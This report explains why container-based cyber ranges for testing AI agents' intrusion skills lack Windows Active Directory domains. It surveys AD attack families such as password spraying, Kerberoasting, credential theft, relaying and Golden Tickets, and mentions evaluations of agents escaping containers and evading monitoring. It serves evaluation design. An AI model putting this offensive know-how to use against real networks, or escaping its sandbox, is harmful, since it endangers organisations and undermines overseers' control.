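# Windows and Active Directory domains as a gap in container-based tests of AI intrusion

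## What is an Active Directory domain, and why do intruders try to control it?

Active Directory (AD) is Microsoft's directory service. It stores records of an organisation's people, computers and permissions, and checks who is logging in and what they may open. The accounts and computers under one directory form a domain. The domain controller is the Windows server that holds the directory and answers login requests.

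To measure how well AI agents can break into company networks, researchers have them attack emulated networks called cyber ranges. Many ranges consist of Linux containers, which are easy to start and reset but cannot host a Windows domain. How much such a test misses depends on what a domain contains and what an intruder can do with it.

It is hard to measure how widely AD is used. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, calls AD the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks worldwide, but gives no percentage. The percentages come mostly from firms with a commercial interest. Frost & Sullivan's *Active Directory Holds the Keys to Your Kingdom, But Is It Secure?*, a white paper promoting a product of the security company Tenable,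 says about 90% of the Global Fortune 1000 use AD. Okta, which sells identity software, puts the figure at 95% of the Fortune 1000, and the security vendor Exabeam puts it at 95% of the Fortune 500. Research papers repeat the claim too. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, dos Santos (2026) gives "over 90%" of the Fortune 1000. None of these figures has an obvious survey behind it, and both the percentage and the list of companies vary between sources, so the agencies' statement without a number is safer to rely on.

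### One employee opens one file

Larch Supplies, a fictional company, has one domain controller, one file server and two workstations. Dana, who works in accounts, uses the first workstation, and Omar, who looks after the computers, uses the second.

The controller stores an entry for Dana, for Omar, for each computer, and for groups such as "Accounts" and "Domain Admins". With each account, it stores a hash of the password, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the password but that nobody can directly reverse. A larger company would run several controllers, each holding a complete copy of the directory and passing every change on to the others, as Microsoft's *Active Directory Domain Services overview* describes.

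Computers have domain accounts, just as people do. When Omar joined Dana's workstation to the domain, the workstation got a machine account with its own password, which it uses to open a protected channel to the controller. The workstation is now a domain-joined host, which means it accepts domain logins and takes settings from the controller.

When Dana logs in to a domain-joined workstation, a domain controller checks her password, according to Microsoft's *Credentials processes in Windows authentication*. A home PC would check it against a list of local accounts on its own disk. The workstation normally makes its request through Kerberos, a login protocol that uses tickets. It derives a key from the password, encrypts the current time with that key and sends the result to the controller. The controller stores the same key, so it can verify the message without the password crossing the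 network. It replies with a ticket-granting ticket (TGT), which proves for some hours that Dana has logged in.

The controller encrypts each TGT with a key derived from the password of a single account, krbtgt. Microsoft's *Key Distribution Center* explains that Windows creates this account together with the domain, gives it a random password, and does not let anyone delete or rename it. Dana's workstation can store the TGT and present it again, but cannot read or alter it.

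Dana then opens a budget spreadsheet on the file server. Her workstation presents the TGT to the controller and requests a service ticket, which is valid only for that server. The controller encrypts the service ticket with a key derived from the file server's account password. The file server decrypts it, reads Dana's identity and groups, checks them against the folder's permissions and opens the file. According to Microsoft's *Kerberos authentication overview*, the server usually does not need to contact the controller. Dana does not type her password again.

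Windows may fall back from Kerberos to NTLM, a protocol more than thirty years old, if Dana reaches the file server by its numeric address or through an old program written to use NTLM. The file server sends a random challenge, the workstation computes an answer from the hash of Dana's password, and the server passes the answer to the controller for checking. One weakness of NTLM is that the workstation gets no proof of which server it is talking to. Another is that a stolen hash works as well as the password, because the workstation computes the answer from the hash.

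Microsoft is trying to retire NTLM. *Advancing Windows security* (Gewida, 2026) sets out a plan to disable it by default for network logins in the next major release of Windows Server, though administrators will be able to turn it back on. DeMichillie (2026), an analyst who follows Microsoft, expects that release in 2027 or 2028. Until then, NTLM remains a normal part of many company networks.

Intruders are very interested in the credentials that stay on the machines. While Dana's session is open, the Windows process LSASS keeps her tickets and password hash in memory so that she can open more folders without logging in each time. The disk holds encrypted passwords for the machine account and for any programs that log in by themselves. It also holds a verifier from Dana's last login, which lets her log in to the laptop when it can't reach the domain, such as on a train. According to Microsoft's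 *Cached and Stored Credentials Technical Overview*, this verifier can't be used to log in to another computer. Hashes of local accounts are more dangerous. Windows adds nothing random to them, so if Omar gave both workstations the same local administrator password, both disks hold the same hash.

Suppose Omar logs in to Dana's workstation with his domain administrator account to fix a printer. Until his session ends, his credentials are in that machine's memory too. Microsoft's *Detecting and preventing LSASS credential dumping attacks* (2022) gives this as a reason attackers target LSASS. Windows has only partial defences. Its Credential Guard feature protects TGTs but not service tickets, according to Microsoft's *How Credential Guard works*.

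The backup program on the file server logs in with a service account, a domain account that belongs to a program rather than a person. Omar sets antivirus and password rules for every machine at once through group policy, the central settings that domain-joined hosts fetch from the controller and apply. Larch could also install certificate services, a Microsoft server role that issues digital certificates, so that staff could log in with a certificate instead of a password. If Larch bought a competitor, Omar could link the two domains with a trust, which lets one domain accept logins that the other has checked. A forest is one or more domains that share a schema (the rules for what the directory may contain) and trust each other, so Larch's single domain is also a forest.

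### The main families of domain attack

The Australian guidance describes 17 common techniques against AD. Most of them abuse features that work as designed rather than programming errors. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, every user in AD has enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses. An intruder normally needs to use several techniques in a row, each supplying the password, ticket or permission that the next one requires. According to dos Santos, it usually takes three to seven to get from a first foothold to control of a whole forest.

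**Guessing and cracking passwords.** An intruder can try one common password against every account in the company, so that no account has enough failed logins for the domain to lock it. On the built-in Administrator account, a correct password works despite the lockout rule. A second login factor helps little once the intruder is inside the network, because NTLM does not support one.

Cracking is quieter because the intruder tests password guesses on another computer, where no lockout applies. In Kerberoasting, the intruder tests them against a service ticket. Any user in the domain can request a ticket to any service from the controller, which encrypts it with a key derived from the service account's password. If Omar chose the backup account's password himself some years ago, the intruder may well crack it. Accounts have a related weakness if an administrator has switched off the encrypted-time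 check at login, usually to support old software. The standard remedy for Kerberoasting is a group managed service account (gMSA), whose 120-character password Windows generates and changes automatically.

**Intruders reuse secrets left on machines.** The typical case is Dana's workstation at lunchtime, where an intruder with administrator rights can take Omar's hash or tickets from memory and use them elsewhere without learning his password. A long password does not prevent this. People also leave passwords in ordinary files on shared drives, and the agencies report that intruders search for them. Group policy used to distribute encrypted passwords, and the encryption key became public around 2012. Microsoft removed the feature in 2014, but the patch did not delete the old entries, and many organisations never deleted them.

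In a relay attack, an intruder receives a login attempt from one machine and forwards it to another, which then treats the intruder as the person logging in. This is possible with NTLM because it does not prove the server's identity. *Microsoft's guidance to help mitigate critical threats to Active Directory Domain Services* (Guo, 2025) adds that Kerberos logins can sometimes be relayed too. Administrators can defend against relaying by configuring servers to require signed messages or to tie each login to its connection, and Windows Server 2025 turns on such protections by default. The attack needs a login attempt to forward. People log in all day on a live network, and intruders can sometimes trigger a login from a machine, such as a domain controller through its printing service.

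Intruders can abuse permissions that have piled up in a directory over the years. For example, the helpdesk group at Larch might be allowed to reset the backup account's password, and the backup account might be a member of Domain Admins because that once fixed a problem. Anyone who controls a helpdesk account could then take over the domain by resetting that password and logging in as the backup account. Some default settings are also loose. An ordinary user can add up to ten computers to a domain unless an administrator forbids it, and each new machine account gets whatever rights the company has given to computers in general.

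Delegation lets a server act on a user's behalf, for instance when an intranet site fetches Dana's files for her. In its oldest form, unconstrained delegation, the server keeps a copy of the TGT of each user who connects, and that ticket is good for any service in the domain. Whoever controls the server can therefore impersonate all of those users. Intruders can also exploit certificate services, which use templates to set who may request which kind of certificate. A badly configured template lets any user request a certificate in someone else's name, including a domain administrator's. The certificate still works after the victim changes their password, until it expires or an administrator revokes it.

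The agencies say the security boundary in AD is the forest, not the domain, so an intruder who controls one domain can reach the others in its forest, even though companies sometimes treat them as separate compartments. Even a one-way trust can give an intruder access in the direction it is meant to block, because the two domains share a password for the trust and the intruder can retrieve it from a captured controller. Intruders can also cross some trusts between forests, because filtering on the trust blocks forged membership of the built-in administrator groups but lets some other groups through.

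A test network can pose each of these problems only if it contains the right parts.

| Attack family | What the network must contain |
|---|---|
| Guessing domain passwords | A domain controller that accepts logins; accounts with weak or reused passwords |
| Cracking passwords from tickets | A controller that issues Kerberos tickets; a service account with a human-chosen password, or an account exempt from the encrypted-time check |
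| Reusing secrets left on machines | Windows hosts with open sessions or stored passwords; other hosts that accept the same accounts |
| Relaying logins | NTLM in use; a person or machine that logs in during the test; a server that lacks the signing or binding protections |
| Abusing permissions | A directory with users, groups and rights between them |
| Abusing delegation | A domain-joined server with delegation rights; a privileged account that connects to it |
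| Abusing certificate templates | A certificate services server with an over-generous template |
| Crossing trusts | At least two domains, each with its own controller, and a trust between them |

Guessing passwords and reusing stolen ones have close equivalents on Linux, so a range without Windows can still test similar attacks. Linux has much less that corresponds to the attacks in the rows on Kerberos tickets, delegation, certificate templates and trusts.

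### Why one domain is enough

Domain compromise means gaining rights equal to a domain administrator's. At Larch, it would give an intruder control of every account and machine, because they all rely on the domain controller to verify identities. The intruder could copy the directory database, which holds password hashes for all users and computers. They could also use the krbtgt key from that database to forge TGTs for anyone, a technique called the Golden Ticket. If a company links AD to Microsoft's cloud services, the intruder can often gain access to those too.

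Removing the intruder is slow. The company has to reset every password in a coordinated way, and reset krbtgt's twice because one reset does not fully invalidate old tickets. The directory also holds a set of keys that protect users' encrypted data and cannot be reset. If an intruder copies those keys, Microsoft's only supported remedy is to build a new domain and move everyone into it.

Ransomware groups want control of a domain controller because it gives them an account that all the machines accept and a place on the network from which they can reach every machine. They need both to encrypt hundreds of machines before anyone reacts. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a controller was the main machine spreading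 the ransomware. These are Microsoft's own figures, from a post that advertises its security software and gives neither a sample size nor a period. BusinessDay's *Identity flaws drive 67% of cyber incidents, Sophos finds* reports a consistent finding from Sophos, a competing security firm, that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to reach an AD server once they were on the network.

The same Microsoft post describes an attack on a small-to-medium manufacturer by a group using the Akira ransomware. The intruders probably came in through the company's remote-access system. They collected stored secrets from many machines, obtained a domain administrator's credentials and logged in to the domain controller. From there they mapped the network, tried to weaken the antivirus software through group policy, and created two new administrator accounts. When Microsoft's software blocked the accounts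 they were using, they switched to a reserve account and tried to encrypt other machines over the network. The software then cut off that account and the controller. Almost every step after the initial entry depended on the network having a domain.

Professional testers pursue the same goal in an assumed-breach test. They start inside the company network, on the assumption that a real attacker will eventually get in, and try to become domain or forest administrator. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) uses this kind of test for AI agents, partly because ransomware incidents often resemble it.

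### Containers and virtual machines

To include a real domain, a test network has to run Windows Server. Virtual machines (VMs) are one of two common ways to run many computers on one physical host. A VM is a software-emulated computer that boots its own complete operating system, including the kernel, the core program that manages memory, processes and hardware. A hypervisor such as Proxmox or Hyper-V shares the physical host among the VMs. Each VM takes up gigabytes of disk and a fixed amount of memory, and can take minutes to start, but it can run Windows on a Linux host or Linux on a Windows host.

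A container is much lighter than a VM. It is a group of processes with its own files and network address, which the host isolates from everything else. It normally uses the host's kernel, so it can start in about a second and one server can hold a great many of them. To another machine on the network, a container and a VM can look much the same, since each appears as an address with some services behind it.

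Test builders can combine containers with full virtual machines (VMs). In dos Santos's experiment, the attacking Linux system ran in a container, while each of the five Windows servers that made up the target domains ran as a full VM.

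## Why are container-based test networks almost entirely Linux?

A container uses its host's kernel, and a Linux kernel cannot run Windows programs. Another reason is that the hacking tasks researchers first gave to AI agents often came as Linux containers already, and these are easy to score and reset.

### A container image has no kernel

Suppose a researcher wants to rebuild Larch's network from containers. Each container starts from an image, a bundle of files that holds a program, its settings and its libraries. Microsoft explains that the image also holds the parts of the operating system that run above the kernel. The container uses the host's kernel.

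A program can reach the disk or the network only through the kernel. To open Dana's spreadsheet, the file server program makes a system call. It puts the file's name and a number that stands for "open a file" where the kernel will look for them, then gives the kernel control of the processor. The kernel looks up the number, checks permissions, opens the file and returns control to the program.

Windows and Linux number their system calls differently, and some Windows operations have no Linux counterpart. For example, Windows programs often read the registry, a central store of settings that Linux does not have. A Windows program would fail even before its first system call, because a Linux kernel does not recognise the Windows file format for programs. The program Wine can translate the requests of many Windows applications into Linux ones, but it does not provide a Windows domain controller.

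A container therefore normally has to match its host's operating system, as Microsoft's *Containers vs. virtual machines* notes, while a VM does not. Two common set-ups that mix Windows and Linux both rely on a VM. Microsoft's *Linux containers on Windows 10* explains that Docker, the best-known software for running containers, runs Linux containers on Windows by starting a Linux VM whose kernel all the containers share. Kubernetes' *Windows Sandbox Example* runs Windows "in" a Linux container by booting a complete Windows 11 VM inside it, which takes at least two processor cores and 4 GiB of memory. The container only packages the VM, so a range built this way is really a VM range.

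### Mixing Linux and Windows

Docker Compose lets a researcher describe a whole network in one text file. For Larch, the file might list a web server, a file server and the attacker's machine, with an image for each and the networks that connect them. One command starts everything on a single host, and another removes it.

If that host runs Linux, the researcher cannot just add a Windows domain controller to the list. Some image names cover several operating systems, and Docker picks the variant that suits the host, according to Docker's *Multi-platform images*. But each variant has to be built from programs written for that system, and there is no Linux variant of a Windows domain controller. In a 2020 thread on Docker's forum, *Cannot use windows image on linux*, a user asked how to get around this and was told to install Windows. Moving the file to a Windows PC would not produce a mixed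 network either, because Docker's desktop software has to be switched between Windows and Linux containers.

Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across several machines, or nodes, can run Windows and Linux containers in the same cluster, but its documentation for version 1.36 describes the extra work this requires. The software that controls the cluster runs only on Linux, so the researcher needs at least one Linux machine as well as nodes running Windows Server 2022 or 2025. A pod, the smallest group of containers that Kubernetes places on a node, cannot contain both Windows and Linux containers. The researcher also has to write rules that tell Kubernetes where each pod belongs, because otherwise it may send a Windows container to a Linux node, where it cannot run.

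According to the documentation, a container's version of Windows Server must also match the node's, although Microsoft has loosened this so that Server 2025 can run containers made for Server 2022. Windows images are large, from 300 MB to more than 10 GB each. The documentation suggests four processor cores, 8 GB of memory and 50 GB of free disk as a sensible default for a Windows node.

By this point the researcher is already running full Windows servers, which is much of the work that containers were supposed to save. The only gain is the ability to run Windows containers, which cannot join a domain or serve as domain controllers.

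### Why the first tests used Linux containers

Many early tests of AI hacking came from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, in which a player breaks into a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string of text, the flag. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about his work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) says that many evaluations in 2023 consisted of graded questions and answers. The institute is a government body that assesses new models, often shortly before their release. It skipped ahead to CTF tasks, first commissioning its own and then adapting public ones.

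CTF tasks suited an institute with only a short time to examine each model. A program can score them by checking whether the agent found the right string. Public tasks also come with a free human baseline, because hundreds of people may have tried them and the organisers often recorded how long the first solution took. But competitors post their solutions online, so a model may have seen them in training.

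The institute's testing software also made Linux containers the easy choice. Inspect, its open-source framework for evaluating models, runs outside the test environment (the sandbox) and sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of the Inspect documentation, lists Docker as the only built-in isolated sandbox. Researchers have to install separate packages to use Kubernetes or VMs.

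Inspect's Docker sandbox also assumes Linux. By default, Inspect starts a Linux container with Python installed. Reading a file from the sandbox requires a Linux container with certain standard Linux programs. One example in the documentation puts the agent's container and a second one named "victim" in the same Compose file, so anyone who follows it gets a small hacking test with a Linux target.

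Containers are also easy to reset. A successful intruder can change files or add accounts, so the next attempt has to start from a clean copy. Inspect gives every attempt its own sandbox and deletes it afterwards. By default it runs up to two Docker sandboxes per processor at once, so a 16-processor machine can handle 32 attempts in parallel. Researchers who want to run a test hundreds of times have good reason to prefer containers to Windows servers that take minutes to boot.

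### Why UK AISI moved to virtual machines

When he gave his talk, published on 9 February 2025, Ghanem thought CTF tasks were no longer enough. He said they usually tested skills on one operating system, and that the targets were "effectively just kind of Linux servers". He wanted the institute to cover what company networks contain, and said it should "definitely" evaluate Windows. He added that this takes skills that people who build CTF challenges for human players don't necessarily need.

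Ghanem's second complaint was that a typical task had at best a handful of containers on a flat network, where every machine could reach every other. An agent could map the whole network with a quick scan. Company networks have firewalls between their parts, many machines that don't help an attacker get further, and clues in one place that only make sense in another. Ghanem said human competitors find exploring such a network boring, which is partly why CTF designers leave it out, but he thought it was one of the most useful things to measure in an AI agent.

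He also wanted tests to include defenders' monitoring tools, to show whether an agent could avoid setting off alarms. He wanted them to score real effects, such as whether the agent copied data out of the network, instead of only whether it found a string.

Most of these problems are not inherent to containers. Ghanem said that one could patch a CTF task by adding a monitor or some decoy machines, and attributed many of the shortcomings to habit. The institute considered extending this approach by keeping Kubernetes and adding tools such as Cilium, which can control which containers may communicate with each other and so would have fixed the flat networks. It rejected this option because hosting systems other than Linux and setting up realistic network monitoring would still have been difficult.

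Instead, the institute chose to install a hypervisor on powerful physical servers and run the test machines as VMs inside it. Ghanem said this gave the institute very fine control over the network, let it run almost any operating system, and made it fairly safe to include old, unpatched software. The institute was exploring the hypervisor Proxmox and a tool called Vagrant, which creates VMs from written descriptions.

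The talk is good evidence of why one well-resourced tester found containers inadequate, but Ghanem presented no results from a Windows range. He said the institute was "going quite deep" on a Proxmox design and had demos he could not show that day. Its ranges at the time used assumed breach, meaning the agent started inside the network, and the institute was not testing whether the agent could then exploit the network's users.

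He also suggested that good ranges are scarce because the people who know how to build a realistic company network are mostly busy defending real ones, which he thought was probably the right use of their time. Some of the ranges he had found came from tests of older kinds of AI. Others were for training people, and often led the player towards one particular weakness.

The institute has since released much of its sandbox software. The Kubernetes plugin for Inspect appeared in December 2024, according to piwheels' package listing, *inspect-k8s-sandbox*. In August 2025 the institute announced three plugins in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. It recommended Docker Compose for getting started, Kubernetes for more complex environments, and Proxmox for high-risk evaluations that need a VM's strong isolation. The institute said it had helped the US government's Center for AI Standards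 and Innovation and two independent evaluation groups, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxes.

That announcement cites security as the reason for using VMs and does not mention Windows. The security concern also comes from kernel sharing, because an agent that finds a flaw in the shared kernel may be able to escape its container and reach the host. In March 2026, UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark that measures whether agents can make this general kind of escape.

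Researchers now have several ways to use VMs with Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* lists the institute's own plugins for Proxmox and for VMs rented from Amazon, as well as a Vagrant plugin by Jason Gwartz. The lack of Windows support in the standard tools is therefore no longer much of a reason to leave Windows out. The remaining obstacle is the work of building and maintaining the Windows network.

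### What container benchmarks measure

Container benchmarks are still useful for measuring many hacking skills. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) combines several of them into one large test. The team works at Alias Robotics, a security company that also entered its own models. The practical tasks all use Docker and run in Kali Linux, a version of Linux with hacking tools included.

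CAIBench includes two well-known benchmarks, Cybench and AutoPenBench, and packages both as Docker containers. Cybench is a set of CTF tasks that many AI companies use to test their models. AutoPenBench tests whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses without help.

CAIBench also has ten exercises that it calls cyber ranges, with 14 challenges in total. In one, the agent has to explore a WordPress website, guess a password, get control of the server and then gain administrator rights through a badly configured Linux permission. Others involve badly written web pages, reused passwords or the analysis of an unfamiliar program. Intruders use these skills against real companies, many of which run Linux web servers. But the exercises are much smaller than the cyber ranges Ghanem described, which were realistic networks with layouts complicated enough to make the agent explore, backtrack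 and reuse what it had learned.

In ten more tasks, two sides each defend their own copy of a vulnerable service while attacking the other's, and a program checks every 60 seconds that the services still work. Two of these tasks include lateral movement, so a container network can test whether an agent uses one machine to reach another.

The benchmark also separates stronger models from weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of the basic CTF tasks and 46% of the Cybench tasks, while the open model Qwen3-32B solved 45% and 10%. GPT-5 had the best score on the cyber ranges, at 60%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones would probably do much better. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues already considered the basic set almost too easy to show further progress.

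A higher score would still not show how well an agent handles a Windows domain. For the cyber ranges and the two-sided tasks, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues list plenty of password guessing and reuse, but no techniques involving Kerberos tickets, delegation, certificate templates or domain trusts.

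## Why can a Windows container not join or run a domain, and what can stand in for one?

Windows containers, which Microsoft has supported since Windows Server 2016, run many kinds of server software but cannot join a domain or act as a domain controller. Replacing a range's Linux containers with Windows ones therefore does not give the range a domain.

A builder who wants to keep using containers has a few substitutes. A Windows container can use an account from a domain that runs elsewhere. The free program Samba can imitate a domain controller on Linux. The builder can also run a complete Windows VM inside a container, which comes closest to a real domain but uses about as many computing resources as any other VM.

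### Two ways to isolate a Windows container

A Windows container needs a Windows host. Microsoft's *Support policy for Windows Server containers in on-premises scenarios* lists Windows Server, Windows 10 and Windows 11 as possible hosts. Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* describes two ways the host can isolate containers.

In process isolation, containers share the host's kernel, much as they do on Linux. Each has its own view of the files, the registry, the network ports and the running processes. In Hyper-V isolation, each container runs inside a small VM and effectively has its own kernel.

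Microsoft demonstrates the difference with a program that keeps sending test messages. Under process isolation, the program appears in the host's process list with the same process number it has inside the container. Under Hyper-V isolation, the list includes the process that runs the small VM but not the program itself. Windows Server uses process isolation by default. Hyper-V isolation is more secure, but Microsoft warns that it makes containers slower to start and does not work with some tools.

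*Overview of Windows Container base images* compares the four base images that Microsoft supplies for building containers. Nano Server is the smallest and lacks PowerShell, the standard Windows scripting tool. Server Core is larger and suits existing server programs. The two largest, Windows (3.4 GB) and Windows Server (3.1 GB), offer the full set of functions that Windows programs can call.

Even a container built from the largest image differs from an ordinary Windows computer because it has no desktop. Nobody can log in to it through Remote Desktop, the usual way to operate a Windows server remotely. Omar therefore could not leave his credentials on a container as he did on Dana's workstation, where he logged in to the desktop to fix something.

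Containers also rely on the host's firewall and antivirus software, and Microsoft does not support running Defender antivirus inside them. This makes them poorly suited to testing whether an agent can evade a machine's own defences.

### Why a container cannot join a domain

A domain member such as Dana's workstation depends on the password of its machine account. Microsoft's *Domain Membership* explains that the domain and the computer each keep a copy, and that a Windows component called Netlogon maintains the computer's copy. The workstation also uses the domain as its time source.

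A member computer changes its machine account password every 30 days by default, as Singh explains in *Machine Account Password Process* (2009). It therefore has to store a different password from the one it received when it joined the domain.

Windows containers cannot join a domain. Microsoft's stated reason is that containers may last only a short time, while Active Directory stores an object for each device and keeps it even when the device is no longer in use. When a container fails, a fresh copy of its image replaces it, normally without the old container's state.

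Microsoft does not explain what would go wrong if a container joined a domain, but one foreseeable problem is a shared machine password. If an administrator could join a container to the domain and save it as an image, every container started from that image would have the same password. Once one container changed it, the others could no longer log in.

Amazon Web Services' *Configure gMSA for Windows Pods and containers* argues that having each container join the domain separately at startup would not make much sense because it would burden the pool of relative identifiers (RIDs). A RID is the number at the end of the unique security identifier that every new account in a domain needs. Domain controllers receive RIDs in pools so that no two controllers issue the same number.

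Running out of RIDs would probably rarely be the main problem. If Larch ran 100 containers and replaced each of them every hour, the domain would gain 2,400 computer accounts a day, or nearly 900,000 a year. A domain can issue about a billion RIDs by default, enough for more than a thousand years at that rate. The accounts left by deleted containers would become a nuisance much sooner. AWS reports that administrators have to clean up the directory when a cluster discards domain-joined hosts, and containers are replaced much more often than hosts.

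These reasons apply less well to a test range, where a builder could keep each container running for a whole attempt and then reset the domain along with the containers, so no dead accounts would accumulate. The restriction still applies because Windows has no supported way to give a container a machine account. According to the Kubernetes design proposal *Windows Group Managed Service Accounts for Container Identity*, the Windows service that creates containers could not use individual computer or user accounts from AD. It accepted only group managed service accounts (gMSAs), which have automatic passwords and also protect against Kerberoasting.

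A Windows container still cannot join a domain under Hyper-V isolation, although it gets its own kernel. Microsoft says that containers use the same images and function identically under Hyper-V and process isolation. Hyper-V's small VM isolates the container more strongly, but it does not add a machine account or the software to manage one. Microsoft's support policy covers both modes and makes no exception to the rule that containers cannot be domain-joined.

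In *I received an error "Unable to load specified offline registry hive"* (2024), a question on Microsoft's support forum, a user reported trying many methods from the internet to join a Windows container to a domain and getting the error in the title. Marcin Policht, a volunteer moderator, replied that joining was unsupported and suggested group Managed Service Accounts (gMSAs) instead. The exchange doesn't establish which missing part of the container causes the error.

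In 2017, Microsoft's *Create a Container with Active Directory Support* said that containers "can't (yet)" act as full members of a domain, which seemed to suggest that they might later. The company's current guidance, which covers Windows Server 2025, no longer includes the "yet".

### Why a container cannot be a domain controller

Running a domain is more demanding than joining one. A domain controller needs the server software for the role (Active Directory Domain Services) and several things that support it.

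A domain controller keeps a lasting database, the directory, in a file on its disk, and it keeps the group policy files in a shared folder called SYSVOL. Microsoft's *Virtualizing domain controllers with Hyper-V* recommends putting both on a separate virtual disk that writes changes directly to storage, so that a crash does not lose them.

**Reliable replication.** Controllers in the same domain copy changes to each other. Each controller numbers its changes, and its partners record the highest number they have received. Suppose Larch had two controllers, A and B, and A had reached change 1,000. If Omar replaced A's database with a copy from change 900, A would give its next 100 changes the numbers 901 to 1,000. B would skip them because it had already received changes with those numbers. Microsoft's *A Windows Server domain controller logs Directory Services event 2095* adds that monitoring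 tools may report no replication errors, because the partners' records show them as up to date.

**DNS** translates names into network addresses. Domain members use it to find a controller through special entries called service records, and the controller needs to update its entries itself. Microsoft's *Deploy AD DS domain controllers* notes that the built-in DNS of its Azure cloud cannot do this, so customers have to provide another. A controller also needs an address that stays the same after a restart. Microsoft's *Preparing for Active Directory Installation* explains that a new controller in an existing domain depends on DNS even during installation, when it must get its pool of RIDs and a copy of SYSVOL from other controllers.

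Machines in a domain need accurate clocks, because Kerberos logins include the current time and by default fail if two machines' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Microsoft recommends switching off time synchronisation with the physical host for a domain controller in a VM, so that the controller takes its time from the domain.

None of these requirements seems impossible for a container. A builder can give one persistent storage and a fixed address, and Microsoft says some DNS functions may work in Windows containers. Microsoft also gives some containers access to AD's management tools, which can administer a domain controller on another machine.

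However, the software for the domain controller itself is missing. In 2018, with Windows Server version 1803, Microsoft reduced the Server Core container image to 1.58 GB by removing parts that did not work in containers or that nobody used there. The removed roles include the domain controller and certificate services, as well as file services, the print server and Remote Desktop, which would have been useful in a range even without a domain controller. Microsoft removed these roles only from the container image, so they are still available in a VM that runs Server Core.

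The larger images do not solve this. Microsoft says that the Windows image lacks server roles. It does not say this about the Windows Server image, but its rule against running AD covers Windows containers in general. Microsoft lists AD in its table of unsupported applications, where it says that AD's "design and purpose" rule out a container and that there is no workaround.

Microsoft's documents show that the domain controller role is missing from Windows containers and unsupported there, but not that it could never run in a container. A long-lived container with its own disk might well meet the technical requirements if Microsoft supplied the software. Samba, an ordinary Linux program, already provides much of the same service.

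VMs have no such restriction, and Microsoft supports domain controllers in them. In its own performance test, a virtual controller was 1% to 11% slower than one on the same kind of server without a hypervisor. Microsoft's *Safely virtualizing Active Directory Domain Services (AD DS)* explains that the hypervisor gives the VM an identifier. Since Windows Server 2012, a controller can use it to detect when someone has returned the VM to an earlier snapshot and protect the directory from the numbering problem.

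### How a container borrows a domain account

Many Windows programs are built to use domain logins, so Microsoft lets containers use a group Managed Service Account (gMSA) as a partial replacement for domain membership. Several computers can share this account without any person knowing its password.

Suppose Larch moves its intranet site into a Windows container. If the container's host is itself a member of the domain, the process works like this:

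1. Omar creates a gMSA called Intranet on the domain controller and specifies which computers may fetch its password. The host is one of them.
2. He creates a credential file, known as a credential spec. AWS's *Learn how to use gMSAs for EC2 Windows containers for Amazon ECS* gives an example, which contains the domain's names and identifiers and the name of the gMSA, but no password or other secret.
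3. When Omar starts the container with this file, the host logs in to the domain with its own machine account and fetches the gMSA's current password from the controller.
4. The host makes the account available inside the container. The site can now use Kerberos as Intranet.

Microsoft's *Orchestrate containers with a gMSA* adds that the container itself must be able to reach the domain controller over the network to get tickets.

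Joining every host to the domain was awkward for companies that replace hosts often. *Announcing Active Directory Identity Improvement on AKS on Azure Stack HCI* (msjingli, 2021) introduced a Microsoft product that removed this requirement. Omar would instead create a second, ordinary domain account with permission to read the gMSA's password, and keep that account's username and password in a secret store, such as Kubernetes' built-in one.

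According to Rancher, which makes software for managing Kubernetes, a Windows program called Container Credential Guard loads a plug-in when such a container starts. The plug-in collects the ordinary account's credentials from the store. Container Credential Guard uses them to fetch the gMSA's credentials from AD, and the software that runs the container passes these inside. (Container Credential Guard is not the Credential Guard feature that protects tickets on Windows computers.) AWS stresses the difference between the ordinary account, which lets the host fetch the gMSA's password, and the gMSA, which is the container's identity.

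On the network, the container appears as the gMSA. According to Microsoft's *Run a container with a gMSA*, this is true on Windows Server 2019 and later even if the builder gives the container a different computer name. Only programs running under the built-in accounts Network Service or SYSTEM use the domain identity. Ten copies of Larch's intranet container could all appear as Intranet, and the Kubernetes design explicitly does not aim to give containers unique identities.

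With the borrowed account, the container in Microsoft's examples opens a protected channel to the controller, obtains a ticket-granting ticket valid for ten hours, and reads the SYSVOL folder. It can also check the domain logins of people who visit a website, if the builder sets up the site to do so. Dana would notice little difference between the intranet site and one on a domain-joined server.

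If the host cannot reach the domain, or lacks permission to use the gMSA, Windows may still start the container normally. Kubernetes therefore recommends checking at startup that the container has obtained its domain identity. Without this check, a tester could blame the agent for failing a test when the domain was not working.

### What gMSA containers leave out of an attack test

The biggest limitation of a gMSA is that it needs an existing domain. Microsoft's *Configure group Managed Service Accounts (gMSA) for Windows containers* requires at least one domain controller running Windows Server 2012 or later. That controller cannot run in a Windows container, so the range needs at least one VM or physical Windows server. Most of the attack families then depend on what that server contains, and the Windows containers add little.

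An agent could guess passwords against the controller, or crack them from tickets, without any Windows containers. For cracking, the builder would have to add a service account with a weak password. The gMSA is a poor target because Windows generates a long password for it.

Windows containers are more useful for tests involving stolen secrets. An intruder who controls the intranet container might use its tickets to reach whatever Intranet has permission to open. If the intruder also takes over the host, every gMSA that the host may use is at risk, because Kubernetes is not designed to keep the accounts from the host. If the host is not in the domain, the intruder could also target the stored password of the ordinary account. However, the containers could not reproduce the most typical case, in which an administrator logs in to an employee's desktop and leaves powerful credentials in memory.

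A relay attack needs a login to forward. Microsoft says scheduled tasks work in Windows containers, so a builder could supply one by having a container contact another server every few minutes. A container could also host a website that accepts Windows logins. But the standard Server Core image lacks the file server and print server roles, which relay attacks often involve.

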